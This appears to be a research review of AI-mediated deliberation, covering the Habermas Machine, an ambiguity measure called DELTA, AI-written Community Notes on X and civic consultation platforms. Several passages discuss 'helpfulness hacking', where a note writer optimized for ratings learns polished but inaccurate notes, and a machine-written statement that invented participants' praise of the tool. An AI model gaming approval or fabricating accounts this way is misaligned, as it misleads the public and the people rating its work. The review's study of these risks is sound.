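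The result also doesn't separate the writer's influence from the search's. Tessler and colleagues suggest applying the same analysis to the whole candidate pool. If a lone dissenter's view had 25% of the weight in the average draft and 15% in the winners, the simulated election would be shifting the text towards the majority, even if the final statements looked nearly proportional.

### Why a fair average can leave people out

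In ten groups of five, each with one dissenter, the dissenter's opinion could get 40% of the weight in five groups and none in the other five. The average would be 20%, exactly proportional, even though half of the dissenters had no influence on their group's text. Those without influence may also have something in common, such as writing in a way that the rater model misreads.

An organizer who wants to protect particular minorities would therefore need results for each group, such as the share of groups in which the minority got less than half of its proportional weight. Even these would describe only past outcomes, whereas a voting rule such as the veto core gives each coalition a definite power in every election, at least over the predicted votes.

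Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a more direct check called knockout regeneration. The system removes one person's contribution, generates the text again, and records which clauses change. This tests whether the contribution caused a clause to appear, which similarity between the two can't show. Because a language model's output varies between runs, the check would need several runs with and without each contribution. In a system that searches over statements, each run would also have to repeat the drafting and the simulated election. Zaghouani presents the method as part of a blueprint and hasn't tested it on group statements.

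In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025), Revel and Pénigaud, who work on AI and democratic theory, propose giving the model invented sets of opinions with a known imbalance and measuring whether its summaries over- or underrepresent the majority. Researchers could then vary the size of the minority or how well it argues and see which of these affects the summaries.

### Defining ambiguity by its consequences

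None of this detects a statement like B, which could reflect all five opinions and still leave the group's position unclear. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) defines a text as ambiguous to the extent that people disagree about how it applies to specific cases. Its measure is called DELTA.

A rater reads the statement and a concrete proposal, then answers two yes-or-no questions: is the proposal compatible with the statement, and does it contradict the statement? With $q$ and $q'$ for the two answers, and 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rater's judgment is

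$$x = \frac{q + (1 - q')}{2}$$

A rater who finds the proposal compatible and not contradictory scores 1, and one who thinks the reverse scores 0. Someone who answers no to both questions scores 0.5. If $\bar{x}$ is the average over all raters, the disagreement about that proposal is

$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1 - \bar{x})$$

This is 0 if every rater gives the same clear verdict and 1 if the verdicts are evenly split. The DELTA score is the average of $d$ over many proposals.

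With the proposed 20p tax to pay for school dentists in poor areas, nine of ten raters might call statement A compatible and one might call it contradictory, so $\bar{x} = 0.9$ and $d = 0.36$. Four might call statement B compatible, four might call it contradictory because they think any such tax is unfair to the poor, and two might answer no to both questions. Then $\bar{x} = 0.5$ and $d = 1$. Of that total, 0.8 comes from the raters who disagree with one another and 0.2 from the two who answered no to both questions.

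A simpler method would be to ask a language model how vague a text is, but the model may judge by how the text sounds. A rule that all new commercial buildings must have net-zero emissions on completion sounds precise, yet a developer and an environmentalist could disagree about whether bought carbon offsets count. To test this, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 statements about an Australian republic. Half sounded vague but had consequences that raters should agree on, and half sounded concrete but depended on a disputed idea. Language models that judged the texts directly ranked them in nearly the reverse of DELTA's order. As the researchers acknowledge, they designed the test to expose that weakness, and DELTA may have weaknesses that a different test would expose.

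### Did vaguer statements win over opponents?

Dong and colleagues applied DELTA to the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly. They scored 612 winning statements from 307 rounds on eight of the nine questions, leaving out the one about the internet because it didn't ask for a policy. GPT-5 took pairs of statements and wrote proposals meant to comply with one statement and violate the other. For each question, 30 simulated people judged 60 of these proposals against every statement.

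The researchers then ranked the statements on each question from clearest to most ambiguous and compared the ranks with participants' agreement. They used the 203 rounds that began with at least one member on each side, which left 1,706 ratings.

With vaguer statements, the share of people who strongly agreed fell significantly, and the shares who slightly agreed or were neutral rose by about as much in total. Disagreement changed only modestly, which suggests that vagueness did little to win over opponents.

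The researchers found much the same in four conversations on Polis, a consultation platform, where people had written the statements. One conversation was about ride-hailing rules in Taiwan and three were about climate policy in Austria. The researchers scored each statement by its approval rate in whichever of the two opinion groups liked it less. Ambiguous statements did not score higher in any conversation. In the one about energy, they may have scored slightly lower, with rank correlations between −0.14 and −0.30 over part of the range of participation cutoffs the researchers tried.

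These results count against the idea that vagueness is an easy way to win approval, but they don't rule it out. The machine might write vaguer statements for more divided groups because nothing specific would satisfy them. Those groups would normally disagree more with any statement, so if they disagreed only about as much as other groups, the vagueness may have reduced their disagreement. Dong and colleagues call their analysis of ambiguity and cross-group support correlational and don't claim that ambiguity caused the pattern.

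Comparing statements that the same people rated would remove this problem. Each group in the assembly rated several drafts and several revisions, and the published data contain about 2,700 statements. If a group's members agreed more with the vaguer of two drafts on the same question, differences between groups couldn't explain it.

### Approved and revised statements

Nobody has published a comparison that shows whether the search makes statements vaguer. Dong and colleagues scored only statements that had won their group's vote, so they could not compare winners with losing statements. They also pooled the first winners with the revised ones. The revisions might be more precise because members had asked for missing details, or vaguer because the machine had removed whatever members objected to.

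The published data would allow both comparisons. But even the losing statements in the assembly had done well in a simulated election before anyone saw them, so researchers would also need unselected drafts to measure the effect of the search.

The aggregation rule probably affects how vague the winning statements are. The group's average falls when someone moves from "strongly agree" to "slightly agree", so a search for the highest average should tend to avoid vague drafts if the rater model has learned that vagueness weakens strong agreement. A search that only aims for everyone to at least slightly agree doesn't penalize that drop.

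The ambiguity scores are rough. Dong and colleagues asked people to apply 20 invented university speech policies to real campus controversies, with 30 people judging each policy. The simulated scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the scores based on their answers. Nobody has done a similar check with the Habermas Machine's statements. One of the simulated people who judged the statements on British prisons was a 67-year-old homeowner in Michigan, because the prompt didn't specify a country.

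While preparing the data, Dong and colleagues cut stray text, which they call misidentified content, from 29 statements. One statement, about prisons, ended with supposed comments from the participants, in which they praised the tool for helping people overcome their fear of working in groups and reported that nobody had strongly disagreed with the majority. It isn't clear whether the participants saw these passages. If they did, the prison statement won their vote despite containing an invented account of the discussion.

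### Bland statements

A statement can be bland without being ambiguous by this definition. "We want children to be healthy" is compatible with a tax, with warning labels and with doing nothing. If all the raters say so, every $d$ is zero and the statement gets the best possible score. To catch blandness, researchers could also use the same answers to count how many proposals a statement rules out.

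Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that searching for endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance." They had not seen this in small groups, where outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. Those ratings don't show that the statements were specific enough to act on.

A simple calculation shows why group size could matter. Suppose one person in twenty rejects any sentence that commits the group to a particular policy. The chance that everyone accepts such a sentence is 0.95⁵, or 77%, in a group of five, but 0.6% in a group of a hundred. A search for unanimous approval would therefore keep many commitments in small groups and almost none in large ones. Average approval is 95% in both cases, so a search for the highest average would not require removing the sentence.

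Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing large groups, though they have not tested the idea. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would help them notice any opinions in the final text that nobody had expressed. But specific proposals could be lost at each level, so the final statement might be as bland as one written in a single step.

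### Should deliberation aim at consensus?

Some political theorists object to the goal itself. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and how morally inclusive that agreement is. According to Zaghouani's summary, Volpe argues that Habermas himself treated consensus as a precondition for the kind of discussion that should guide deliberation, not as a goal that deliberation should be organized to reach.

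*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the machine's design narrows what counts as political, simplifies deliberation and gives people a secondary role. For example, participants never have to answer one another's arguments. A commentary in Communications of the ACM accepts the study's statistics but also considers its view of deliberation too simple.

High approval ratings can't refute these objections, because the five people discussing sugary drinks could all accept statement B without learning that they disagree about what is fair.

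Revel and Pénigaud add that support from both sides can be a poor guide to what a population thinks. In their example, 100 Republicans agree with each other on one set of issues and 100 Democrats on another, while one Republican and one Democrat share a view on something else. A rule that selects views with support in both parties would pick that view, although only two of the 200 people hold it. A minimum level of approval would prevent this extreme case, but a view with modest support on both sides could still displace the issues that people care about most.

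They also argue that no procedure can discover a group's true will, because reasonable procedures give different answers. They would therefore use AI-written statements as "compasses" that help people explore their own and others' views, but not to settle binding decisions. In an ordinary election, everyone can see that each person has one vote and how the votes are counted. People can't inspect a language model's reasoning or hold the model responsible for its choice, and they might defer to it because it seems cleverer than they are.

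The Habermas Machine partly addresses the concern about transparency. Anyone can check its voting rule, but the network that predicts the votes is much harder to inspect.

As an alternative, Revel and Pénigaud describe a system that asks each person about their views and then has a language model summarize both the consensus and the conflicts that can't be resolved. The system might not need predicted votes. They note that in an earlier experiment by Sara Fish and colleagues, participants liked statements written directly by a language model about as much as statements from a more elaborate method that used predicted ratings. But they concede that predicted votes make it possible to explain why a statement was chosen, and that a language model's own explanation of its summary would be unreliable.

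### The developers' replies

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues respond to concerns similar to those of Volpe and Palomo Hernández, though they name neither. They use "common ground" to mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. A statement of common ground could therefore report that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would set the agenda for the next discussion. The machine's outputs are proposals that people can criticize, revise or reject, and the researchers don't intend it to produce binding policies on its own.

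They accept that private, written mediation does little to build trust or empathy, but argue that it may make people more candid. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants usually said they had influenced the outcome and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

The reply about common ground persuasively describes what such a system could do, but the 2024 statements mostly took the form of shared beliefs, and the endorsement question asked whether participants personally agreed with them. An organizer who wants an honest account of a disagreement should instead ask participants to rate how fairly the text describes everyone's position, and train the rater model to predict those ratings.

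Zaghouani suggests changing what the search rewards as well. Each draft would have to name the conflicts that remain, and its score would be

$$\alpha \cdot \text{endorsement} + \beta \cdot \text{coverage} + \gamma \cdot \text{diversity} - \delta \cdot \text{erasure}$$

Coverage measures how well the draft matches each cluster of opinions, diversity does the same for minority clusters, and erasure measures how much important criticism the draft leaves out. Participants' representatives and the facilitators would agree on limits for the four weights beforehand. This would make it harder for statement B to win by leaving out the tax. But the three added terms rely on similarity between embeddings, so a draft could score well by mentioning a criticism and dismissing it. A large pool would give the search more chances to find such a draft.

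Organizers who want people to discuss the statements could also show more than one. The search already produces drafts that divide the group, along with predictions of who would support each. The five could read statement B alongside one draft that accepts the tax and one that rejects it, and discuss what B leaves open.

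## Field data: AI-written notes on X

On X, unlike in the experiments, volunteers' ratings determine whether the public sees an AI-written note. X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on September 2, 2025. An AI writer is an account that a developer connects to X's systems. It receives posts that users have requested notes on or asked Grok, X's chatbot, to fact-check, and it proposes notes for some of them. The notes are labeled as AI-generated. Only people can rate them, and the Community Notes formula determines which ones to show, as it does for volunteers' notes.

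### AI writers and human raters

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) argues that people trust Community Notes because of who judges the notes, so it matters less who drafts them. (Three of the paper's nine authors work on Community Notes at X.) AI could research and draft notes faster than volunteers and cover misleading posts that nobody has time for. Volunteers would still write about breaking news, specialist subjects and posts whose meaning an AI misses.

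They also want to use the ratings to train the AI models that write the notes. The models would learn to write notes that a simulated jury predicts will get higher helpfulness scores. The Supernotes experiment used a similar jury, but for search rather than training.

The first risk they list is "helpfulness hacking". If helpfulness ratings don't match accuracy perfectly, a writer optimized for ratings may learn to produce inaccurate notes that are polished and neutral in tone. A more capable model could also assemble impressive sources for almost any claim. They also worry that AI notes will converge on an "optimally inoffensive" style, that volunteers will lose interest in writing, and that there will be more notes than people can rate.

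### Which writers search over drafts

The field data can test the search only if an AI writer drafts several notes for a post and picks one by its predicted score. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer that does this, called Community Writer, which X's own Community Notes team runs. In June 2026, Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed.

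For each post, two versions of Grok, one with extra training on Community Notes data, write up to three drafts each. A small model called ClaimOpinion scores the drafts, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one from each version. ClaimOpinion learned from the outcomes of past notes and raters' tags on them. It predicts whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claim and avoids opinion.

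This is a small best-of-N search. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three drafts averages about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, less than half as far as the best of 16. ClaimOpinion also gives each draft a single score instead of predicting what particular people would think, so it can't show which side would object to a draft. It can still learn about cross-group approval indirectly, because past notes reached helpful status only if people with different viewpoints liked them.

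The surviving drafts then go through several filters. One is a custom Grok model that predicts whether volunteers will find the note helpful. Another compares the note with the writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures. These filters mostly determine which posts get a note. In the largest feed, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts in June and submitted notes on 8,981 of them (11.7%). A writer that predicts well which posts people will agree about can have a high success rate even if its wording is ordinary.

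The AI writer that Li and Bakker tested writes a single draft of each note rather than searching over several. Grok gathers evidence, and GPT-5-mini decides whether the post needs a note and, if so, writes it. ClaimOpinion then checks the note, and other tests check its length and links. X's collaborative notes, which volunteers help revise, also start from a single draft. If that draft fails a quality check, Grok tries again up to ten times and stops at the first draft that passes.

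The methods of most other AI writers are unknown. They can all get a ClaimOpinion score before submitting a note, so some may be searching too. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Nathan Young (2025) reported that his team's notes had over 700,000 views in their first three weeks. He later found that his writer was producing too many mediocre notes and strengthened its filter for satire and rhetoric.

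Most field results are about AI drafting in general. Even for the Community Writer, nobody has compared the draft that ClaimOpinion picks with one picked at random. Miller and colleagues compared the Community Writer with all other AI writers combined. Among notes with enough ratings for a verdict, the Community Writer's notes reached helpful status more often (p = 0.037). But the other writers used different models and worked mostly from smaller feeds, so the search may not have contributed to the difference.

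The missing experiment would measure how much the search adds. X could run it fairly easily by having the Community Writer submit a random draft instead of the top-scoring one on some posts, then comparing the volunteers' ratings. In June, the Community Writer already had permission to submit a second note on a random 10% of posts.

### Why the success rates disagree

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counts 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Li and Bakker found that X showed a smaller share of their own AI writer's notes than of human notes. Their AI published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts between November 2025 and January 2026, and volunteers had written 1,332 notes on about half of those posts. X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

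The table shows these figures next to Li and Bakker's adjusted comparisons. The second row comes from De and colleagues' study of collaborative notes, which they left out of these two percentages.

| Comparison | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| All notes on X, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| All notes on X, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| One AI writer and human notes on its posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
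| The same, with at least 10 ratings per note | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| The same, with at least 30 ratings per note | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| The same, for notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| The same, using only people who rated every note on the post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The human rate doubles between the first row and the third, which suggests that the choice of posts strongly affects the rate. Volunteers can write about any post, including ones that hardly anyone sees, while AI writers receive only posts that somebody has already questioned. Human notes also include many warnings about cryptocurrency scams. In 17.6% of their notes, volunteers said the post was not misleading, an option that AI writers don't have. The gap the R Street Institute found could therefore arise even if AI and human notes were equally good.

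Li and Bakker's AI writer was at a disadvantage because it had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. As a result, on posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes received 22. According to Miller and colleagues, a note needs about ten ratings to have a realistic chance of appearing. In Li and Bakker's data, 30% of the AI notes and 14% of the human notes had fewer than that. Excluding those notes narrows the gap from five percentage points to two.

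This correction is imperfect because the number of ratings depends partly on how good a note is. Volunteers may skip notes they don't find helpful, and a note that X shows to everyone will collect more ratings afterwards. Comparing notes written within an hour of each other avoids most of this problem, but leaves only 190 AI notes and 215 human ones, so the difference between them has a margin of error of about eight points.

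Li and Bakker's strictest comparison uses only people who rated every note on a post. This leaves about eight ratings per note, so hardly any AI or human notes score high enough to be shown. The average helpfulness score was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes, a small but statistically significant difference. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the remaining comparisons.

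Whether AI or human notes did better on the scores X actually gave them depends on how the pairs are weighted. The AI note scored higher in 52.3% of pairs of an AI and a human note on the same post. If every post counts equally, the figure is 46.4%, with a 95% interval from 42.8% to 50.1%. The AI writer probably did better on posts with many human notes, some of which would have been weak.

On comparable posts, this writer's notes were about as likely to appear as the volunteers' notes and clearly less likely to be marked as not helpful (1.1% compared with 4.1%).

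The R Street Institute proposes a different correction, which counts only notes with a final verdict. Of those, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were rated helpful. On this basis, it estimates that X would show another 6,193 AI notes if volunteers rated the 7,040 that have too few ratings. But only a fifth of AI notes had a verdict. If volunteers tend to skip notes they consider pointless, the unrated notes are worse than the rated ones and the estimate is too high.

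By June 2026, X's own writer, the Community Writer, had begun to benefit from earlier access to posts. Accounts with a good record get access to larger feeds, where posts arrive sooner. The median post was about ten hours old in the smallest feed and three hours old in the largest. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. Speed therefore partly explains its high share of shown notes and its even higher share of views of shown notes (55%).

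### Approval in the middle and on the right

Li and Bakker also grouped raters by their position on the viewpoint line and estimated how differently each group rated AI and human notes, on a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful"). Raters in the middle and on the left rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. On the right, the difference was only about 0.01.

In a version of their model that treats viewpoint as continuous, the AI notes' advantage disappears at about 0.55 on the right, and raters further right prefer the human notes. De and colleagues class anyone beyond 0.5 as ideologically extreme. The simple averages are more favorable to the AI notes. For the average AI note, 73% of right-leaning raters' ratings were "helpful", compared with 67% for the average human note, but these averages don't adjust for differences between raters.

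This pattern can produce high scores under the Community Notes formula, because a note's score is roughly the rating someone in the middle of the line would give it. A writer can therefore raise its scores by pleasing moderates while people on the right remain indifferent. The advantage over human notes comes mainly from the center and the left, although the simple averages fit Li and Bakker's description of their results as evidence of acceptance across the political spectrum.

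On the same posts, raters tagged AI notes as having good sources more often than human notes (58.2% against 51.2%) and as argumentative or biased less often (15.4% against 22.3%). The complaint that most set AI notes apart was that the note wasn't needed, which came up in 36.6% of critical ratings for AI notes and 25.7% of those for human notes. The AI writer sometimes corrected jokes or personal opinions as if they were factual claims. Searching over wordings can't fix this, since every draft in the pool would be equally unnecessary.

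### Notes that volunteers help to revise

X introduced collaborative notes in February 2026. They add a round of criticism like the one in the Habermas Machine. An experienced volunteer flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and other volunteers rate it and suggest changes. Grok then either revises the note or leaves it unchanged. De and colleagues analyzed every collaborative note up to May 5, 2026, a dataset of 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

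About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim, 21% were about whether the post needed a note, and 16% were requests for more context. Nearly half of all suggestions contained neither a link nor a checkable claim. Grok was most likely to adopt criticisms of sources (38%) and editing suggestions (31%), and it adopted only about 1% of value judgments. In just under 5% of suggestions, volunteers objected to the use of AI in Community Notes.

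The final versions scored higher than the first drafts on average, and notes with more versions improved more. Among 285 revisions that adopted a suggestion, those responding to a challenge to the note's claim gained about 0.085 more on the helpfulness score than the others. That is about the same as the difference between Supernotes and the best existing notes. Suggestions from ideologically extreme volunteers were associated with smaller gains.

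Some of this improvement may be due to chance. X replaces a note more readily when people have rated it not helpful, so many revisions start from an unusually low score. A note with an unlucky first set of raters would tend to score higher next time even if Grok changed nothing. Only 41% of the people who rated the first version also rated the second. X could measure this effect by sending some drafts out again unchanged.

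Even after revision, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status. Each version counts as a separate note, so the rate per post could be higher, but not much above 3%. A shortage of ratings probably explains much of this. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, half the number a note effectively needs to appear. Other AI notes had a median of 12 raters, and human notes had 23.

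The posts may also have been harder or more obscure, since 76.5% of them had no other proposed note. For those posts, a collaborative note was the only chance of a correction. But the success rate is too low to show whether AI drafting works better with human criticism than without it.

### How a few accounts came to write half the notes

In November 2025, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* reported that eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes that the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of them, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. In June, the Community Writer alone wrote 52%.

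Indicator described a shift of power to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. The June figures suggest that power has shifted to X itself, because its team runs the Community Writer, using several accounts. Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer has no private access to X's data and follows the same rules as outside writers. Anyone can also read its code. But one company now designs the scoring formula, trains a writing model on the results and produces most of the notes that appear. If that model has a blind spot, it could affect half of the notes the public sees.

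X's quotas encourage this concentration. They depend on a writer's hit rate, which is the share of its notes that reach helpful status minus the share marked not helpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and a hit rate of 20% allows 500, so a writer whose notes are slightly more persuasive can soon write ten times as many. In effect, the quotas also search over writers for approval, using real ratings instead of predicted ones.

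So far, AI notes seem to have added to human notes more than they have replaced them. The R Street Institute found that volunteers kept writing about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026. In four weeks of June, the Community Writer submitted roughly 40,000 notes. If that was 41% of the total, everyone else still wrote about 58,000, though other AI writers wrote some of those. By September 2026, X was showing 86% more notes a day than before the first AI writer arrived.

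Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had no note by a person. Miller and colleagues infer that volunteers saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. In some cases, perhaps nobody was interested in writing one anyway. Another 30% had no AI note, so volunteers still covered many posts that the AI writers missed.

AI notes have also used fewer ratings than Li and colleagues feared. The Community Writer's notes received 22% of all ratings in June. This is partly because the Community Writer deletes a note as soon as early ratings suggest it will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Early deletion saves volunteers' time, but it means a note that starts badly with one side has less chance to win over the other.

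### Whether the approved notes are true

None of these success rates can reveal helpfulness hacking. Suppose that 10% of an AI writer's notes contain a serious error, and that volunteers approve 18% of its accurate notes and 6% of its inaccurate ones. X would show 16.8% of its notes, and 3.6% of those would be wrong. If the writer then learned to make its inaccurate notes as convincing as its accurate ones, X would show 18% of its notes, only slightly more than before, but 10% of those would be wrong, almost three times the earlier share.

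The available checks on accuracy are limited. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center, who did the analysis for CJR, found numerous AI notes that were inaccurate or missed important context. One gave January 2021 as the end of Donald Trump's presidency, although he was serving his second term when the note was written. Volunteers kept the false notes cited in the article from appearing, which is some evidence that human rating works as a safeguard, but mistakes this obvious are easy to catch. The researchers also give no error rate.

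One of the false notes did damage even though it was never approved. It claimed that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston in October 2025 was from 2017. Volunteers who could see proposed notes shared screenshots of it, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted. The AI writer later corrected itself. Human rating can't prevent this kind of spread, because volunteers have to see a note before they can reject it.

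Li and Bakker checked the reliability of the websites that the notes cited. On a five-point scale of factual reporting, the AI writer's sources averaged 3.5 and the volunteers' 3.2. They could rate only 58% of the AI writer's links and 38% of the volunteers', and many of the unrated links led to social media. A note can also misrepresent a reliable source. When volunteers criticized a note, they called AI notes incorrect about as often (24.0%) as human ones (22.6%), so the higher-rated sources don't seem to have led to fewer perceived errors.

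The labels AI writers attach to their notes are even weaker evidence, because they show only what the writer claimed. AI writers marked posts as containing manipulated media in 39.4% of their notes, compared with 13.3% for volunteers. The R Street Institute suggests that this reflects a natural advantage at detecting altered images and video. However, Li and Bakker's AI writer had little or no advantage in ratings on posts about AI-generated content, and Li and Bakker point out that it had no tools for detecting AI-generated images.

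Most parts of the Community Writer are designed to win approval: the choice of posts, the training of one of its two writing models, the scoring of drafts and the deletion of notes. The exception is a filter for posts with images or video, which compares the post with screenshots of the cited sources. If a note says a video is old, for example, the source has to show the same video. This should catch some errors like the one about the Boston protest. Miller and colleagues don't report how accurate the resulting notes are. They cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but those notes predate the first AI writers.

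Low approval is also a poor guide to accuracy. Many of the rejected AI notes that the R Street Institute examined were factually correct but missed the point of the post, such as one that explained the origin of a meme character in reply to a joke. ISD, an organization that studies disinformation, found that accurate and well-sourced notes about politically charged events often never appeared. An AI writer that learns from approval will therefore learn to avoid such events, even when it could write a correct note about them.

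Fact-checkers could measure accuracy directly by judging a random sample of AI notes, including shown, rejected and unrated ones, without knowing the ratings or who wrote them. With 1,000 shown notes and a true error rate of 4%, the margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points. To test whether the search favors persuasive errors, they would also need the discarded drafts. If the drafts that ClaimOpinion ranked first contained more errors than random drafts for the same posts, the search would be making the notes less accurate.

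## Reports from public consultation platforms

Governments and civic groups have run consultations with thousands of participants, far more than the groups of five in the Habermas Machine experiments. In the largest consultations described here, people cast the votes themselves, and AI did only part of the other work.

| Platform and use | Who writes the statements | Real or predicted votes | How the platform picks statements | What happened to the result |
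|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polis with Sensemaker, Bowling Green, 2025 | Residents | Real | Moderators remove repeats, and an AI report highlights prominent ideas | Fed into a plan for 2050 |
| Remesh, United Nations | Participants | Real, with gaps estimated | Support from people who otherwise differ | Peacebuilding work |
| We the People, United States, 2025 | AI, from participants' answers | Real | Unclear | A declaration of ideals |
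| Habermolt, 2026 | AI agents | Predicted | Schulze method | No reported use in a decision |

### Polis and Sensemaker in Bowling Green

On Polis, participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike into clusters and looks for statements that every cluster approves of. Boehmer and colleagues note that Taiwan and Australia have used Polis for national policymaking.

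The consultation in Bowling Green, a city in Warren County, Kentucky, asked what the area should be like in 2050. Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered* reports that 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes over 33 days. They voted on 3,940 ideas, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*.

Residents had submitted more ideas than that. Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050*, about a week before the conversation ended, that moderators had cut some 5,500 submissions to nearly 3,500, mainly because many repeated each other. The organizers also started the conversation with statements from local volunteer groups that had tried the tools a few months earlier.

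After voting closed, Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that runs on the Gemini model, grouped the ideas by theme and measured how much agreement each had attracted. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) lists 12 topics and 70 subtopics, or about 56 ideas per subtopic. In Bowling Green, Sensemaker only clustered and summarized the ideas. It did not add statements to the vote or predict anyone's opinion.

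Sensemaker did save a lot of reading. Darshana Narayanan, who managed the project on the ground, told the Bowling Green Daily News (*BG 2050*) that going through thousands of lines of text had been slow and costly for human facilitators. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports a saving of 28 days of work and adds that 83% of residents surveyed expected the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan. Both figures come from the vendor, and neither measures the report's accuracy. A simple test of accuracy would be to have people sort a random sample of the ideas by hand and compare their topics and levels of agreement with Sensemaker's.

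The county's chief executive, Doug Gorman, said he was struck by the consensus on some of the larger ideas. Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* reports that redeveloping the riverfront, for example, had over 80% positive feedback. This support doesn't show how much the votes changed the plan, since local leaders may have favored the idea already. The participants also volunteered, so even a million votes can't show what the other nine tenths of the city's residents think.

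A pilot in Chattanooga, Tennessee, gives residents a bigger role after an AI tool has selected proposals. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide, the tool picks out the proposals on parks and transit with the broadest support, and a group of residents then develops them into policy.

### Filling in the missing votes

The average participant in Bowling Green voted on about 131 ideas, or 3.3% of the total, so about 97% of the possible votes were missing.

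Participants in smaller consultations also vote on only a small share of the statements. Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill report in *Polis 2.0* that they recruited over 1,000 Americans to discuss AI. The participants wrote about 1,000 statements, and the organizers added another 150. Each person voted on 77 statements on average, or about 7% of the total.

The gaps matter because the people who happen to vote on a statement may come mostly from one side. Suppose 60% of participants belong to cluster A and 40% to cluster B. A proposal for a new bus line has votes from 90 people in A, of whom 81 approve, and from 10 people in B, of whom 3 approve. Its raw approval is 84%. If the other members of each cluster would vote like those who did, the estimate for everyone is

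$$0.6 \times 0.90 + 0.4 \times 0.30 = 0.66$$

and approval in cluster B is only 30%. A platform that ranks statements by their estimated approval in the least favorable cluster would put the bus line far down the list, although it looked like one of the most popular ideas.

A finer method fills in each cell separately. It infers a person's position from all their votes and a statement's position from all the votes it has received, then predicts the missing vote from the two, much as the Community Notes formula does. Revel and Pénigaud group Polis, Remesh and Community Notes in one family. All three infer people's underlying preferences from a grid of statements and ratings, then favor statements that appeal to people who otherwise have little in common. Remesh is the least documented of the three here. Boehmer and colleagues mention that the United Nations has used it for peacebuilding, but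 that doesn't show how well it worked.

Estimates like these can be badly off. With 3 approvals out of 10 votes, cluster B's true approval of the bus line could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The highest estimates also tend to be too high, an effect called the winner's curse. If 1,000 statements were equally popular in a cluster and each estimate had a standard error of 5 points, the top estimate would be about 16 points too high. The platform can fix this with fairly little effort by asking more people to vote on the leading statements before it publishes them.

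Vote estimation bases its predictions on votes already cast on sentences that participants wrote, while a search over AI-written drafts bases them on the text. The method described above doesn't use the text, so polished prose can't raise a sentence's predicted approval unless it has already won over real voters. But the method can't score a sentence that nobody has voted on. A rater model can, which is why Boehmer and colleagues can treat every possible statement as a candidate. The search can then find a compromise that no participant thought of, but every vote for it is a guess until people see it.

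### AI-written statements with human votes

In September 2025, Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a public opinion organization, asked over 2,400 Americans what freedom and equality mean to them. The project, We the People, recruited about five people from each of the country's 435 congressional districts. *Visualizing "We the People"* (2026) describes three rounds. Participants first answered questions, and an AI asked follow-up questions tailored to their answers. They then reflected on the group's views. Finally, the AI wrote statements meant to express broad agreement, and the participants rated them. Most of the 26 statements had over 80% agreement.

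These percentages come from people's actual votes, so they don't depend on a rater model. However, Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* doesn't report whether the AI wrote more statements than people saw, or what rule it used to choose among them. We therefore can't tell from this project whether selecting among drafts helped.

High agreement is also easier to reach on ideals than on policies. Power 107's *AI polling* quotes a statement that the law should apply to everyone in the same way, which people who disagree about policing or taxes could all accept. Another statement it quotes, that equality means the same opportunity to succeed and no guarantee of the same results, is more informative because it rules out defining equality as guaranteed equal results.

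An overall approval rate of 80% implies substantial approval within a group only if the group is large. If a population is split evenly between two camps, at least 60% of each camp must have agreed. But a minority that makes up a fifth of the population could have rejected the statement unanimously.

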